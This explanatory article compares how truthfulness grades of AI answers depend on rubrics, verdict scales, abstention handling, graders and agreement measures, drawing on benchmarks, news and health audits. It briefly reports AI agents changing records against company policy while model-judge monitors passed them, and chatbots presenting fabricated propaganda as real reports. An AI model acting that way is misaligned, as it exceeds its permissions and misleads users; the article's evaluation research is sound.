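# Comparing truthfulness grades of AI outputs across different graders, rubrics and verdict scales

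## What goes into a truthfulness grade?

A truthfulness grade is a verdict on whether something an AI system wrote is true. Researchers, news organisations, fact-checkers and AI companies all assign such grades, usually to a batch of answers, and publish the result as a single figure, such as the share of accurate answers. The verdict comes from a grader, which can be a medical expert, a paid crowd worker or another AI model (a "model judge"). Figures from different evaluators rarely measure the same thing, although they often appear to. Two evaluators can publish very different numbers about the same chatbot while agreeing on every fact.

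Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat a cold, and the answer makes four claims: viruses cause colds, antibiotics do not work against them, most people recover within about ten days, and a large dose of vitamin C taken after symptoms start ends a cold overnight. Every grader knows that the vitamin C claim is wrong and the other three are right.

A grader who counts claims scores the answer at 75%. A grader who fails any answer containing an error marks it "incorrect". One who gives an overall impression might well choose "mostly true". A grader interested in harm might call it "somewhat problematic", a label from the audit of five chatbots' health advice described in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). The claim of an overnight vitamin cure plausibly meets that audit's definition of a problematic response, which is one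 that could plausibly steer a lay user towards an ineffective treatment or into harm.

The gap can widen over a batch. If a model writes 100 answers like this one, each with one error in four claims, its accuracy is 75% by claim and 0% by answer. Another model that gets every claim right in 75 answers and every claim wrong in the other 25 would score 75% by both measures. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the errors are spread across answers.

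### The choices behind a grade

A published truthfulness grade depends on seven choices: the sample of questions, the unit of grading, the evidence the grader may use, the rubric, the verdict scale, the grader, and the rule for combining the verdicts into one figure. The unit of grading is whatever receives one verdict, such as a claim, a whole answer or a conversation. The rubric is the set of written rules for what to check and which verdict to give. The verdict scale is the set of labels or numbers the grader can choose from.

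The choice of prompts alone can change the result a lot. In the health audit, the researchers wrote prompts meant to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledged that this may have overstated how common problematic content is. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the roughly 50 "highly problematic" responses, so the same chatbots would probably have looked safer if more of the questions had been closed.

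Graders who score each claim separately still have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. If a grader splits "most people recover within about ten days" into two claims, one about recovery and one about its length, the answer about colds has four correct claims out of five, and its score rises to 80%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports that splitting text into claims improves accuracy somewhat but adds noise. The survey found no criterion in the literature that guarantees the split will preserve truth.

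Evidence matters because graders usually check claims against a source, and the source has gaps. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) note that most automated systems assume a source such as Wikipedia is trustworthy and treat a claim as true if it is consistent with that source. Because these systems often don't assess the evidence itself, they recommend the labels "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false". If the permitted source has nothing on how long colds last, the claim about recovery is unsupported even if it is true.

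Rubrics differ in what they check and in how they treat abstentions, which are outputs that decline to answer or make no checkable claim. *VERDI* (2026), a paper on model judges, describes one rubric for whether a source document supports each claim and another for whether details such as dates and quantities match. A preliminary rubric checks whether the output contains any attributed factual claims. An output with none, such as an evasive answer, automatically passes the accuracy rubrics.

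Other evaluators count abstentions as failures or exclude them. A model that answers 60 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and declines 20 has an accuracy of 60% if abstentions count as failures, 75% if they are excluded and 80% if they count as passes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, therefore lists the treatment of refusals and partial answers among the details to disclose, along with the definition of correctness, the rubric and the model judge's prompt.

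### Unordered, ordered and equal-interval scales

Verdict scales come in three kinds. An unordered scale only sorts outputs into groups, such as "wrong date", "wrong person" and "invented source", without ranking them. An ordered scale also ranks the labels, as in "false", "half true", "true". An equal-interval scale ranks them and makes each step the same size, like degrees on a thermometer.

Most truthfulness scales rank their labels but don't define the distances between them. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020), in which crowd workers rated statements by politicians, discusses this problem with the six-label scale of the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Mistaking a "true" statement for "mostly true" is clearly a smaller error than mistaking it for "half true". But nothing establishes that the single step from "pants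 on fire" to "false" is smaller than the three steps from "barely true" to "true".

Anyone who averages ordered labels has to decide how far apart they are, usually by numbering them 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) points out that any such numbering is one of infinitely many. The choice can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A receives ten verdicts of "half true", while model B receives six of "true" and four of "false". If "false" counts as 0, "half true" as 1 and "true" as 2, A averages 1.0 and B averages 1.2. If "half true" counts as 1.5 instead, the labels stay in the same order, but A leads by 1.5 to 1.2.

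Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that rounding to whole labels can reverse a comparison even when the labels are equally spaced. For example, graders might perceive quality on an even scale from 0 to 5 and round up. If one model's two answers have underlying qualities of 3.0 and 2.0, they receive a 3 and a 2. If the other model's answers are both at 2.1, they each receive a 3. The weaker model then gets the higher average grade, 3.0 to 2.5. Such reversals can happen only when the two models are within one step of each other on average, which is common when a new model only slightly improves on an old one.

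Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) describes a dispute nearly a century old, in which some statisticians defend averages as robust and others show that they produce false findings and hide real ones. Roitero and colleagues used the mean, while conceding that the median is the orthodox choice, and found that the mean of ten workers' ratings matched expert labels better. The median and the most common label discard information. If six of ten verdicts are "false", both measures give "false", whether the other four verdicts are "pants on fire" or "true".

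A sensible compromise is to publish the count of each label along with the average. Readers can then compare the share of each model's verdicts that fall at each label or better. If one model's share is at least as large as the other's for every label, its average will be at least as high under any numbering that keeps the labels in order.

### Misleading, unverifiable and outdated answers

Placing verdict labels on an ordered scale assumes that they differ in the amount of one thing. PolitiFact's definitions, written for human claims, combine two things: accuracy and the need for clarification. In January 2015 a commentator claimed that the US Senate had already voted on more amendments that year than in all of 2014. The count was 16 to 15, so the claim was accurate, but PolitiFact rated it "Mostly True". Sharockman (2015), in *Inside the Truth-O-Meter, understanding the difference between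 True and Mostly True*, responded to the angry reaction by explaining that both labels mean "accurate", but "Mostly True" also means that the claim needs clarification.

WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* gives the full list of definitions. A similar shift occurs at the other end of the scale, where "Pants on Fire" means both inaccurate and ridiculous. So the scale measures completeness, then accuracy, then absurdity. The answer about colds also can't get "mostly true" under these definitions, because one of its claims is wrong.

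"Misleading" is the hardest label to place. In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the individual statements are literally true. Yi's example is a social media post with correct figures for US poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. A grader that checks each claim separately would pass the post, but it invites readers to credit one president and blame the other, and gives too little weight to the pandemic and to temporary relief programmes.

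Misleadingness and falsehood tend to go together. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a model judge's misleadingness scores for human claims that PolitiFact had rated. Claims rated false or mostly false averaged 0.914, while claims rated true or mostly true still averaged 0.727. Two thirds of the true or mostly true claims were "mostly true", a label for claims that need clarification, which may partly explain the high score.

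In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) asked 200 crowd workers to rate 180 statements by politicians for overall truthfulness and on seven further dimensions, including correctness, precision, neutrality and completeness. Correctness tracked overall truthfulness most closely. For the PolitiFact statements, the rank correlation with overall truthfulness (1 for an identical ordering, 0 for no relation) was 0.53 for completeness, 0.48 for neutrality and 0.43 for precision. The researchers conclude that the dimensions capture different things. That is probably right, but individual workers agreed very little with one another, and noisy ratings would also lower the correlations.

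"Unverifiable" means that the available evidence can't settle whether a claim is true. Guo and colleagues give the example "I woke up at 7 am today", which may be true even though nobody can check it. An evaluator who places "unverifiable" halfway between false and true treats missing evidence as half an error. "Outdated" describes an answer that used to be true, such as one that names last year's record holder. PolitiFact rates statements on what was known at the time, but someone who asks a chatbot a question today usually wants today's answer, so a grader has to know which date to use.

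### Three kinds of comparability

Two graders can give the same verdict on each output, report the same overall rate, or rank AI models in the same order. If both grade the same outputs, identical verdicts guarantee identical rates, and identical rates for every model guarantee an identical ranking, but the reverse is not true. For example, two graders who each pass 80 of the same 100 answers can disagree on as many as 40, because the 20 that one fails may all be among the 80 that the other passes.

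A grader can rank models correctly even when it misestimates their accuracy. For example, a grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones would report 76% accuracy for a model whose true accuracy is 80%, and 62% for a model whose true accuracy is 60%. The order is right because the grader errs at the same rates for both models. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that constant error rates across models are enough to recover a ranking when there are two verdicts, but not when there are three or more.

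A grader's bias can also vary between the systems it grades. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search engines, individual relevance labels from model judges matched human labels about as well as in earlier work. But the model judges ranked every search system built on a language model above certain reference systems, while human judgments ranked them below.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five model judges re-judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses on which people had already voted. All five had low agreement with the human votes on individual pairs, with a median of 0.22 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the human ranking of the nine AI systems varied far more. Two judges came close to that ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and one was nearly unrelated to it, at 0.17. The votes recorded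 which response people preferred, so the numbers do not apply to truthfulness, but they show that a judge with low agreement on single items may rank systems much as people do or very differently.

The kind of agreement needed between graders depends on how their grades will be used. Replacing an expert with a model judge, or translating one organisation's labels into another's with a fixed table, requires matching verdicts on individual outputs. Comparing two published accuracy percentages requires matching rates, which is also the aim of correcting a percentage for the grader's errors. Someone choosing between two AI models needs only the ranking. If different graders have judged different models, even the ranking is uncertain until someone adjusts for each grader's severity, the tendency to give lower verdicts than others would to the same outputs. Linking two scales through answers that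 both graders have judged can make rates and rankings agree while individual verdicts still differ.

### Reliability and validity

Verdicts are reliable when different graders agree, or when one grader gives the same verdict on two occasions. They are valid when they are right about what the evaluator meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random errors to lower reliability and systematic errors to lower validity. Adding graders reduces the effect of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but doesn't correct a mistake that all the graders share.

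Measured reliability depends on whether the same judge or a different one repeats the grading. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), model judges were consistent with themselves 86% of the time on repeated trials and with one another 76% of the time. Rerunning a single judge will therefore make the verdicts look more reliable than they are.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that a grader can be reliable without being valid. AI agents handled airline and retail customer-service requests, and a model judge read the transcripts and passed or failed each one. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed only 56.2% of the time with a check of whether the database had ended up in the correct state. In 11 cases that human annotators confirmed, the agent had changed a record against company policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that the rules did not allow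 it to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of these cases, and a stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly.

Validity also depends on the purpose of the grade. Ten graders who fail any answer with an error will all mark the answer about colds "incorrect", so their grades will be perfectly reliable. That verdict is valid for measuring how often users meet a false claim, but not for measuring how much of what they read is false. A grader's good record on one set of questions also doesn't establish that its grades will be valid on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked model judges by their agreement scores on three benchmarks, and some judges' ranks changed substantially between benchmarks.

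## What do published figures on the accuracy of AI answers count?

Most published accuracy figures come from benchmarks and audits. In a benchmark, many models answer a fixed set of questions, and a model judge usually grades the answers. Audits test a few popular chatbots, and the graders are often journalists, fact-checkers or doctors.

Short-answer benchmarks ask for a single fact. The best known is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it to 1,000 questions, corrected some of the reference answers and rewrote the judge's instructions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 difficult questions that an AI agent wrote on subjects such as law, health and software engineering.

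Other benchmarks grade longer answers. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits an answer into claims and checks each one. SAFE and VeriScore followed in 2024. FACTS Grounding, one of the tests in Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), checks whether an answer keeps to a document supplied with the question.

The audits tested different chatbots, and some of the results are already old. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated news answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The health audit discussed earlier, Tiller and colleagues' *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, appeared in BMJ Open in April 2026 but covers answers that Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and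 Grok gave in February 2025.

*Introducing NewsBench*, published by the startup Forum AI in May 2026, covers several months of tests on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, to question the same four chatbots, plus Copilot and Meta AI, in mid-July. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026.

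| Scheme | Labels | Unit of grading | Grader | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | correct, incorrect, not attempted | short answer | model judge | share correct, or an F-score |
| SimpleQA Verified | correct, incorrect, not attempted | short answer | model judge | F-score |
| AA-Omniscience | correct, partially correct, incorrect, not attempted | short answer | model judge | correct minus incorrect, per 100 questions |
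| FActScore | supported, not supported | claim | people or a model judge | average share of claims supported |
| SAFE and VeriScore | supported, not supported | claim | model judge with web search | F-score that also rewards the number of supported claims |
| FACTS Grounding | grounded, not grounded | whole answer | several model judges | share of answers that are grounded and address the request |
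| EBU and BBC | no, some or significant issues, on each criterion | whole answer | journalists | share with at least one significant issue |
| Tiller and colleagues | non-, somewhat or highly problematic | whole answer | two experts per subject | share somewhat or highly problematic |
| Forum AI | pass or fail on accuracy, neutrality and sources | whole answer | model judges tuned to match experts | share failing on at least one |
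| NPR | debunk, muddled, fail | whole answer | journalists | share of debunks |
| Full Fact | ratings on five criteria | repeated answers to one question | fact-checkers and data scientists | findings for each criterion |

### Short answers and abstentions

SimpleQA labels a response correct, incorrect or not attempted, depending on whether it contains the reference answer and whether it contradicts that answer. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, even if the response marks van Dijk as uncertain. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does an incomplete response that doesn't contradict the reference answer. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because of ambiguity or disagreement between reputable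 sources, so even a perfect model might not score 100%.

The benchmarks' definitions give six different figures for the earlier example of a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20.

| Figure | Calculation | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 / 100 | "overall correct" in SimpleQA; "accuracy" in SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience |
| 75% | 60 / 80 | "correct given attempted" in SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified |
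| 66.7% | harmonic mean of 60% and 75% | "F-score" in SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified |
| 20% | 20 / 100 | "incorrect" in SimpleQA |
| 40 | 60 − 20 | "Omniscience Index" in AA-Omniscience |
| 50% | 20 / 40 | "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience |

Whether a guess raises a model's expected score depends on which figure is used. A guess can never lower the share of all questions answered correctly, so answering every question maximises that share. A guess raises the expected Omniscience Index only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The F-score falls between these two. It equals 2*c* / (*N* + *A*), where *c* is the number of correct answers, *N* the number of questions and *A* the number of attempts. One more guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For the model in the example, that threshold is one in three.

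Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest an alternative, in which a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a model's total is positive only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, which was not true of any model they tested. The Omniscience Index deducts one point for a wrong answer. A model that declined every question would score 0 on it, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 at the benchmark's launch.

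How a metric counts abstentions can also change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o attempted 97% of the questions and answered 34.4% of the full set correctly, while Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and answered 19.2% of the full set correctly. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude Opus 4 got 54.1% right and GPT-4o got 35.5%. The F-score puts GPT-4o ahead, 34.9 to 28.3. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, as the Omniscience Index does, would put Claude Opus 4 ahead, about 3 to −28.

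AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is especially easy to misread because its denominator is the number of questions the model did not get right. At launch, GPT-5 on its "high" setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. A model that attempts every question and never gives a partially correct answer has a hallucination rate of 100% even if it misses only one question. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* uses the same term for the share of a chatbot's references that are fabricated.

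Even "accuracy" has more than one meaning. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), which has the same three labels as SimpleQA, calls the F-score "accuracy". By that definition, the model in the example would have an accuracy of 66.7%.

The same label can mean different things in different studies. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on memory in language models, uses SimpleQA's three labels but instructs its judge to mark incomplete answers as incorrect. SimpleQA Verified's instructions are a little inconsistent about incomplete answers. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, they give "Malia." as an example of an incorrect answer, but they class an answer that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other daughter as not attempted.

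Near misses in numbers cause similar problems. SimpleQA's judge had to check numbers to the last significant figure, so it failed an answer of 103 km for the length of a cycling race when the reference answer was 105 km. Haas and colleagues gave numerical questions an acceptable range where approximate answers made sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on the same 1,073 questions then rose from 56.5% to 58.4%. AA-Omniscience has a separate "partially correct" label for near misses, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. A partially correct answer doesn't change the number of correct minus incorrect answers, but it lowers accuracy as much as a wrong one.

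### Long answers and source documents

FActScore breaks a long answer, originally a biography, into small claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the average share of claims that Wikipedia supports, excluding prompts the model declined to answer. In its basic form, it favours models that give short answers and stick to safe facts.

SAFE and VeriScore check claims with web searches and give credit for the number of supported claims, up to a target, *K*, that the evaluator chooses. They divide the number of supported claims by *K*, capping the result at 100%. The final score is the harmonic mean of that figure and the share of the answer's claims that are supported. VeriScore checks only verifiable claims, so advice and opinions don't count as unsupported.

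The choice of *K* can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, nine of them supported, and another makes 60, of which 51 are supported. The short answer scores higher on FActScore, by 90% to 85%. The long answer scores higher when *K* is 64, by 82 to 24, but the short answer scores higher when *K* is 9, by 95 to 92.

FACTS Grounding gives each answer a single verdict. The judges check whether the answer addresses the request, so that a model can't pass by saying almost nothing, and whether the document provided supports its claims. Because the judges check claims against the document, an answer can fail for including a true statement from the model's memory or pass despite repeating a mistake in the document.

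FACTS Parametric, another test on the same leaderboard, measures almost the opposite ability, because the model has to recall facts without web access. Wikipedia must support every reference answer. The designers chose topics that interested many users, but kept only questions that were difficult for models and whose answers don't change over time. A model's scores on the two tests could therefore differ widely and both be correct.

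### News and health audits

Journalists in the EBU and BBC study rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. A "significant" accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead the reader, while minor inaccuracies counted as "some issues". The headline figure of 45% is the share of answers with at least one significant issue on any of these criteria. Including answers with only "some issues" raises it to 81%.

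Neither figure is a rate of factual error. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, and the category included answers with no direct sources. Significant accuracy issues, which included inaccurate quotations, affected 20%.

The study's appendix lists how many answers received each label. On the general accuracy question, which is separate from the one about quotations, the journalists found significant issues in 464 of the 2,709 answers (17%) and some issues in another 840 (31%). An error rate of 17% (significant issues only) or 48% (both labels) would have represented the ratings just as accurately.

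The recount also changes the ranking of the assistants. Gemini had by far the worst headline figure, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because 72% had significant sourcing issues. But it had the lowest rate of significant issues with general accuracy, at 14%, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. If minor inaccuracies count too, Gemini's rate rises to 50%, close to ChatGPT's 51% and above the rates for Perplexity and Copilot.

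The headline figure from the health audit also depends on which ratings are counted. Tiller and colleagues had two experts in each subject rate the 250 answers, and the experts rated 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. BMJ Group led with the combined figure of about half, but counting only the highly problematic answers would have given about a fifth.

The threshold also affects how the chatbots compare. Response quality was similar across the five overall, but Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict, according to HealthDay (2026). The experts also considered false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, so an answer could probably count as problematic without containing a false statement.

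Other medical audits report much lower rates when graders count dangerous answers instead of errors. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of answers about a wrist injury, eight of 44 answers (18.2%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none contained potentially harmful advice. The chatbots included ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are much newer than the models in the BMJ Open audit. The rosacea study cites earlier work by Draelos and colleagues, who rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic, but only 5% and 13% as unsafe.

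Forum AI's two election figures are further apart. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, while 90% failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. About 54% of the answers must therefore have failed without a factual error. An answer failed if it cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, even if its information was right.

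Across all subjects, about 30% of answers had a factual error. The rate ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Forum AI describes the 12,542 answers as "expert-judged", but the verdicts came from model judges that agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. The model judges' mistakes may have raised or lowered these rates.

NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NPR then checked whether each response began with a direct correction, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR graded a response "debunk" if it passed all three checks, "fail" if it passed none and "muddled" otherwise.

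On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes both muddled and failed answers. When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it used a narrower definition of failure, counting only answers that did not challenge the false story at all.

Answers that present a false claim as true and later cast doubt on it are the hardest to grade. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France, Meta AI presented a fabricated story as a real magazine report, then added in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers like this as debunks. Google objected to the method, saying that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links. Both positions are reasonable, but a user who stops reading after the first paragraph may believe the story.

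Full Fact rates AI answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. In the first phase, its team annotated repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Some models presented outdated information as current, or gave rules that applied in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

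Consistency is unusual among these criteria because a grader can't assess it from one answer. Reducing repeated answers to a single accuracy figure also requires a rule for combining them. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded versions of the same questions and calculated accuracy in several ways. If a model answers four of five wordings correctly, it scores 80% on that question by the average, 100% if one correct answer is enough and 0% if all five must be correct. Average accuracy usually differed by no more than five percentage points between wordings, but for some models the verdict differed on up to 23% of questions.

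### What a recount can and cannot fix

Differences in thresholds, denominators and rules for combining criteria affect only how verdicts are counted, so readers can undo them if the evaluator publishes the verdict on every output. Totals are often not enough. For example, the EBU and BBC appendix lists 464 answers with significant accuracy issues and 848 with significant sourcing issues, but not how many had both, so the share with at least one of the two could be anywhere from 31% to 48%. Readers could calculate the exact share from a file with one row per answer.

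Totals also aren't enough to convert an error rate per claim into a rate per answer, because the result depends on how the errors are spread across answers. NPR cites a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. If every overview had ten claims and unsupported claims occurred independently, about 69% of overviews would contain at least one. If the unsupported claims all fell in the same overviews, only about 11% would. Researchers can calculate the exact share from claim-level verdicts if they record which overview each claim came from, but they can't recover claim-level verdicts from verdicts on whole answers.

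A recount can also show which figures from two studies match most closely. Forum AI's 30% covers any answer with a verifiable factual error, however small, so the closest figure in the EBU and BBC study is the 48% that includes minor inaccuracies, not the published 20%. Forum AI's error rate is therefore the lower of the two when the closest figures are compared, though it looks higher next to the published 20%.

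Recounting the results cannot explain the remaining 18-point gap. Forum AI tested newer models on different questions and used model judges instead of journalists. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own news sources where possible, which may have affected both the answers and the sourcing problems.

The choice of questions can affect an accuracy figure more than anything else. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Haas and colleagues also selected for difficulty and tested the models without web search. With search and other tools, scores were nearly perfect. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting in February 2026. The best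 systems got more than 90% right on multiple-choice questions, but lost 11–13% when they had to write their own answers. A score on obscure facts recalled from memory is a poor guide to how often a chatbot with web search misreports the news.

Results also vary under a shared rubric. The German broadcaster DW found significant issues in 53% of the answers it assessed for the EBU and BBC study, compared with 45% overall. It found significant accuracy issues in 29%, compared with 20% overall. These gaps may come from differences in the answers, in how the journalists graded them, or both.

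Sometimes figures differ even when the questions and labels match. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Faghih and colleagues report 19.8% for GPT-4o on a random subset of 1,129 of the questions in their original wording. Sampling error for a subset that large should be only a few points. The model version, the prompt or the judge might explain the difference, but finding out would require comparing the individual answers and verdicts.

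Some differences remain because the graders checked different things. NPR checked the gist and central facts of each story, not every sentence, so an answer could count as a debunk and still contain a wrong date. FACTS Grounding measures whether a document supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. To get a rate of factual error for either set of answers, someone would have to grade them again with a new rubric.

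## How is agreement between graders measured?

Regrading two sets of answers with one rubric makes the results comparable only if the graders apply the rubric in the same way. Researchers check this by having several graders judge the same outputs and measuring how closely their verdicts agree. The most common measures are listed below.

| Measure | Suited to | What counts as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
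| Percentage agreement | labels | any two different labels |
| Cohen's kappa | labels, two graders | any two different labels, after a correction for chance |
| Weighted kappa | ordered labels, two graders | different labels, with more weight on labels that are further apart |
| Krippendorff's alpha | labels or numbers, any number of graders | whatever kind of difference the researcher specifies |
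| Correlation | numbers or ranks | scores that don't rise and fall together |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | numbers, any number of graders | any difference in score, including a constant one |

A May 2026 study by Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform, illustrates most of them. Lenz took 1,000 claims submitted by its users and asked five model set-ups to label each one "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False". The set-ups were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro with web search, and Sonar Pro, which also searches the web. The claims were not AI outputs. The study had no reference verdicts, so it measured whether the models agreed, not whether they were right.

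The panel split on 67% of the claims, and 21% of the claims received both "True" and "False". In August, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) published a second version in *Beyond Benchmarks*. The lead author is Lenz's chief executive. In that version, the panel split on 63% of the claims, and only 3% of the claims received both "True" and "False".

The second version used new claims, newer models that could all search the web, and five labels with definitions, so its figures are not corrections to the May study. Any of these changes could explain the drop from 21% to 3%, and *Beyond Benchmarks* warns against comparing the two versions' numbers.

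### Percentage agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs to which two graders give the same verdict. In the May study, it ranged from 53% for three of the ten pairs of graders to 75% for the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro. Pairs agreed on 60% of claims on average, but all five graders agreed on only 33%. Adding a grader can create a disagreement on a claim but can't remove one, so an agreement rate for five graders can't be compared with a rate for two.

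Percent agreement is hard to compare between studies even when the number of graders is the same. Artstein and Poesio (2008) give two reasons in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey about people who label text. First, graders match by chance more often when there are fewer labels. If they choose at random, they match half the time with two labels but only a quarter of the time with four. Second, graders match by chance more often when one label is much more common than the rest.

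### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two graders achieve:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. It counts all disagreements equally, so "True" against "Mostly True" is as much of a disagreement as "True" against "False".

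Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, both without web search, agreed on 53% of the claims in the May study and used the scale very differently.

| Verdict | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | Both, by chance | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 38% | 54% | 20.5% | 38% |
| Mostly True | 26% | 3% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Misleading | 19% | 3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| False | 17% | 40% | 6.8% | 17% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 28.7% | 61% |

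The chance that both models give "True" is 38% of 54%, or 20.5%. Adding the same product for the other labels gives a chance agreement of 28.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.53 − 0.287) / (1 − 0.287), or about 0.34.

The last column shows how much agreement these distributions allow. Gemini gave "Mostly True" to 3% of claims, so the two models can have agreed on that label for at most 3% of claims. Adding up the smaller share in each row gives a maximum possible agreement of 61%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.45. The models disagreed on 47% of claims, and 39 of those 47 percentage points were unavoidable given how often each model used each label.

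Gemini gave "False" to 40% of claims and Claude to 17%, and the ceiling doesn't explain why. Claude may have rated many of the same claims as "Misleading". In that case, the models mostly differ over where "Misleading" ends and "False" begins, and linking their scales could remove much of the disagreement. Or Claude may have judged many of them to be true. Distinguishing these cases requires the claim-by-claim verdicts. A rough check is to merge "True" with "Mostly True" and "Misleading" with "False", then recalculate the ceiling. It would be 93%, so the difference in how often the models used each merged label would force them to disagree on only 7% of claims.

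Percent agreement and kappa should also be calculated on the same outputs. *Reliability without Validity* reports that on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, 85% agreement between a model judge and people corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The 85% figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The correction for chance therefore explains only part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.48, and the ties probably explain much of the rest.

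### When nearly every answer is true

When nearly all the answers are true, kappa can be low even if graders rarely disagree. Artstein and Poesio describe a case in which 95% of items fall under one of two labels. Chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so two graders who agree on 90% of the items agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

Suppose two graders each fail five out of 100 answers, with only one failed answer in common. They agree on 92 answers, but kappa is 0.16. If each grader failed 50 answers and they still agreed on 92, kappa would be 0.84.

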